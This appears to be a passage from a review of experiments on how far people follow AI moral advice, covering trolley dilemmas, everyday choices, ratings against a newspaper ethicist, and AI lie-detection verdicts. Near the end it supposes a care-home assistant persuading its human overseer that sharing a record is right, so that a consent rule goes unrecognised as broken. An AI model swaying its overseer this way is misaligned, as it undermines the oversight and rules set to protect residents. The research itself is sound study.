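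On the bridge problem, 63% approved of pushing the stranger when ChatGPT's advice was in favor of it, compared with 25% when the advice was against it. For the moral adviser, the figures were 72% and 17%. Both sources also influenced judgments on the switch problem. Krügel and colleagues describe the two sources' effects as almost the same, but on the bridge problem the gap was 38 points for ChatGPT and 55 for the moral adviser, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .054). Knowing that the advice came from a chatbot may have slightly reduced its influence.

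When the researchers asked participants whether they would have made the same judgment without the advice, 80% said yes. Many of them could be right. If the advice raised approval in one group and lowered it in the other by the same amount, only about 19% of people would have to change their minds to produce a 38-point gap. Participants' answers about what they would have judged on their own are better evidence that they underestimated the advice's influence. Those answers differed depending on which advice they had read, which wouldn't have happened if they had been right.

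In a follow-up, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, tested whether ChatGPT's arguments were what persuaded people. They gave 1,269 people the bridge problem and removed the reasons from half of the advice, leaving only the recommendation. These are the shares who approved of pushing the stranger:

| Adviser | Reasons given | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
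|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% |
| Moral adviser | Yes | 75% | 18% |
| Moral adviser | No | 78% | 19% |

The reasons made no significant difference. The researchers conclude that advice offers people an easy way to escape a dilemma, whatever its source. That would explain the results, but they didn't measure whether people wanted an escape. Neither experiment had a group that judged without advice, so we can't tell whether advice to push changed more minds than advice not to push.

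### Everyday dilemmas and absurd advice

In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) used more ordinary problems than whether to push a stranger off a bridge. In one, someone has agreed to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds that it would fetch $300 online. In the first experiment, 189 people read advice written by GPT-4o and labelled as coming from either ChatGPT or a man with a doctorate in philosophy. Those who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish, on a 100-point scale, than those who read generous advice. The label made no detectable difference to this effect, although participants rated the philosopher as more reliable (58 out of 100, compared with 51 for ChatGPT).

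The second experiment tested whether getting bad advice from a chatbot would make people less likely to follow its later advice. After answering a dilemma, 490 people asked a live chatbot two questions of their own. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to be either helpful or useless. When one participant asked how to deal with teammates who weren't doing their share, the useless version recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plants. Participants rated the useless version's advice at −33 on a scale from −50 to 50, compared with 38 for the helpful version. Both versions then gave the same sensible-sounding advice on the original dilemma, and the useless version's earlier bad advice did not detectably reduce its influence.

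This is very different from the airline study by Dietvorst and colleagues, in which people turned away from a model after seeing its errors. A forecast is only a number, so its source's record may be the best guide to its quality, but people can read moral advice and judge it for themselves. In a third experiment, Landes and colleagues found that advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with none, while patently absurd reasons may have made it less persuasive. People seem to reject moral advice when it looks ridiculous, which gives them little protection against bad advice that is well written.

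*Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports two studies with 1,925 people. ChatGPT's advice had about as much influence as an expert's, but neither influenced certain moral decisions, particularly those based on negative emotions.

### How people rate a model's moral advice

People also think highly of language models' moral advice when they don't know where it came from. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's advice with the advice the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah gives in his *New York Times* column, The Ethicist. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and found the model's slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's,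 and about equally nuanced.

Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) examined whether people would go to a machine for moral advice, which these ratings don't measure. Their study, *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, used 642 people, 20 dilemmas from the same column and GPT-4 advice written in Appiah's style. Participants who saw only the dilemmas preferred an AI to a human expert 27% of the time. Those who saw both pieces of advice with truthful labels chose the AI's 47% of the time, and those who saw them without labels chose it 54% of the time.

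Part of the rise from 27% to 47% may come from a change in the question. The first group said whom they would rather ask, while the others said which advice was more useful. The last two groups answered the same question about the same advice, so the label itself lowered the preference for the AI's advice by about 7 points, much less than the first group's answers would suggest.

People may praise AI moral advice partly because it is well written. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 US adults who didn't know the source rated GPT-4's moral evaluations higher than students'. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the result to style. High ratings also don't show that the advice is sound. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*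 describes research in which language models favoured inaction in moral dilemmas even more than people do, and had a systematic yes–no bias that people didn't share. Like ChatGPT's contradictory answers on the trolley problem, these faults show up only when someone compares answers to many questions.

### Advisers who count lives

The content of moral advice also affects how much people trust the adviser. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four studies with 2,604 people. In the first, 1,008 people in the UK read advice on moral dilemmas from human or AI advisers. The advisers either gave utilitarian advice, which here meant sacrificing one person if that saves more lives, or said that killing is simply wrong.

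People trusted the AI advisers less than human advisers who gave the same advice. The reported test statistics imply a gap of about 0.4 standard deviations in people's average ratings. Participants were also less willing to trust the AI on other issues, by about 0.5 standard deviations, and would blame someone more for following its advice, by about 0.2. When they agreed with a recommendation, they were less confident that they would agree with the adviser again if it was an AI than if it was human, as if the AI had been right by luck.

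Myers and Everett found that participants distrusted utilitarian advisers most when a death was the means of saving others, as in smothering a crying baby so that soldiers don't find a group in hiding. Participants were more accepting when the death was a side effect, as in diverting poisonous gas into a room with fewer people. Disagreement with the advice explained much of this distrust, but even after adjusting for it, people trusted the utilitarian advisers less in both kinds of dilemma.

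People did not clearly penalize AI advisers more than human advisers for giving utilitarian advice. But the later studies found that people expect AI to be utilitarian, so they may distrust an AI adviser before it has recommended anything.

### Verdicts that someone is lying

Whether someone is lying is a question of fact, but accusing them has moral consequences. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) asked 373 people to judge the truthfulness of written accounts of events such as car accidents and missed deadlines. Each account came with a verdict that the researchers had made up and attributed to an AI, on a scale from −50 (definitely a lie) to 50 (definitely true). They told some participants that the AI was 89% accurate and others that it was 54% accurate.

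When the AI rated an account as a lie, participants' own scores were on average 19.4 points closer to the honest end of the scale than the AI's. When it rated an account as true, their scores were 5.3 points closer to the lying end. The gaps were larger when the AI was more confident, especially when it was confident that an account was a lie. Departing from the AI's scores made participants less accurate. Given one true account and one lie at random, the better AI rated the true one as more honest about 90% of the time, while participants who had its help did so 76% of the time.

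Loconte and colleagues suggest that people overrate their ability to spot lies, usually presume honesty and worry about accusing someone falsely. People who thought they were better than the AI did depart from its judgments more (a correlation of .34).

However, these averages don't require any special resistance to confident AI. The verdicts were about 25 points from the midpoint on average. Suppose people give the AI a constant weight of 0.5, and their own impressions average 14 points towards honesty:

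after a verdict of "lie": 0.5 × (−25) + 0.5 × 14 = −5.5

after a verdict of "true": 0.5 × 25 + 0.5 × 14 = 19.5

The first result is 19.5 points closer to honesty than the AI's verdict, and the second is 5.5 points closer to lying, which almost exactly matches the experiment. A more confident verdict is usually further from a person's own impression, so a constant weight produces a larger departure from the verdict. Balakrishnan and colleagues found this habit of constant weighting in demand forecasting. A group that judged the accounts without AI would have shown how strongly people leaned towards honesty.

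The experiment also did not pay participants for accuracy and had no consequences for the accused. People may respond differently when they choose to consult the machine. Loconte and colleagues describe an experiment by von Schenk and colleagues in which people who asked for an algorithm's verdict were more likely to follow its accusations than people who were shown the verdict automatically.

### Deciding and advising

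People can object to a machine making a decision and still follow its advice, because they can think its answer is right without thinking it should have the authority to decide. Bigman and Gray gave 100 people the surgery story and asked who should decide. Most (64) chose the doctor with the machine's advice, 32 chose the doctor alone, and 4 chose the machine.

Giving the doctor the final say may not change much, though. If the doctor follows the machine's recommendation in 95 cases out of 100, patients get nearly the same decisions as the machine alone would give them. The doctor may also believe that these judgments are independent, as many of the trolley participants seem to have believed about theirs. A person can therefore sincerely oppose machines making moral decisions while letting a machine determine most of the moral decisions they make themselves.

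As an overseer, the duty manager is like someone receiving advice, so the experiments on influence are the better guide to what the manager will do. The resident is more like Bigman and Gray's participants, who judged whether someone else should hand a decision to a machine. The manager would face that question too if the care home considered letting the assistant send records without review.

In their seminar slides *AI-Powered Moral Advisors*, Ostermaier, Uhl and Krügel (2023) call the human in the loop "a placebo rather than a panacea". That is too broad a claim about overseers in general, because the trolley participants had no responsibility for anyone and nothing to lose, whereas a manager has to answer for the decision. If other people judge as Myers and Everett's participants did, the manager will also be blamed more for following an AI's moral advice than for following a colleague's.

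None of these experiments gave people a written rule. The consent rule gives an answer even where moral opinion is divided, so a manager who wants to avoid the dilemma can obey it. But people's moral opinions also affect whether they think an act breaks a rule. If the assistant persuades the manager that sharing the record is right, the manager may be less likely to see sharing it as a breach.
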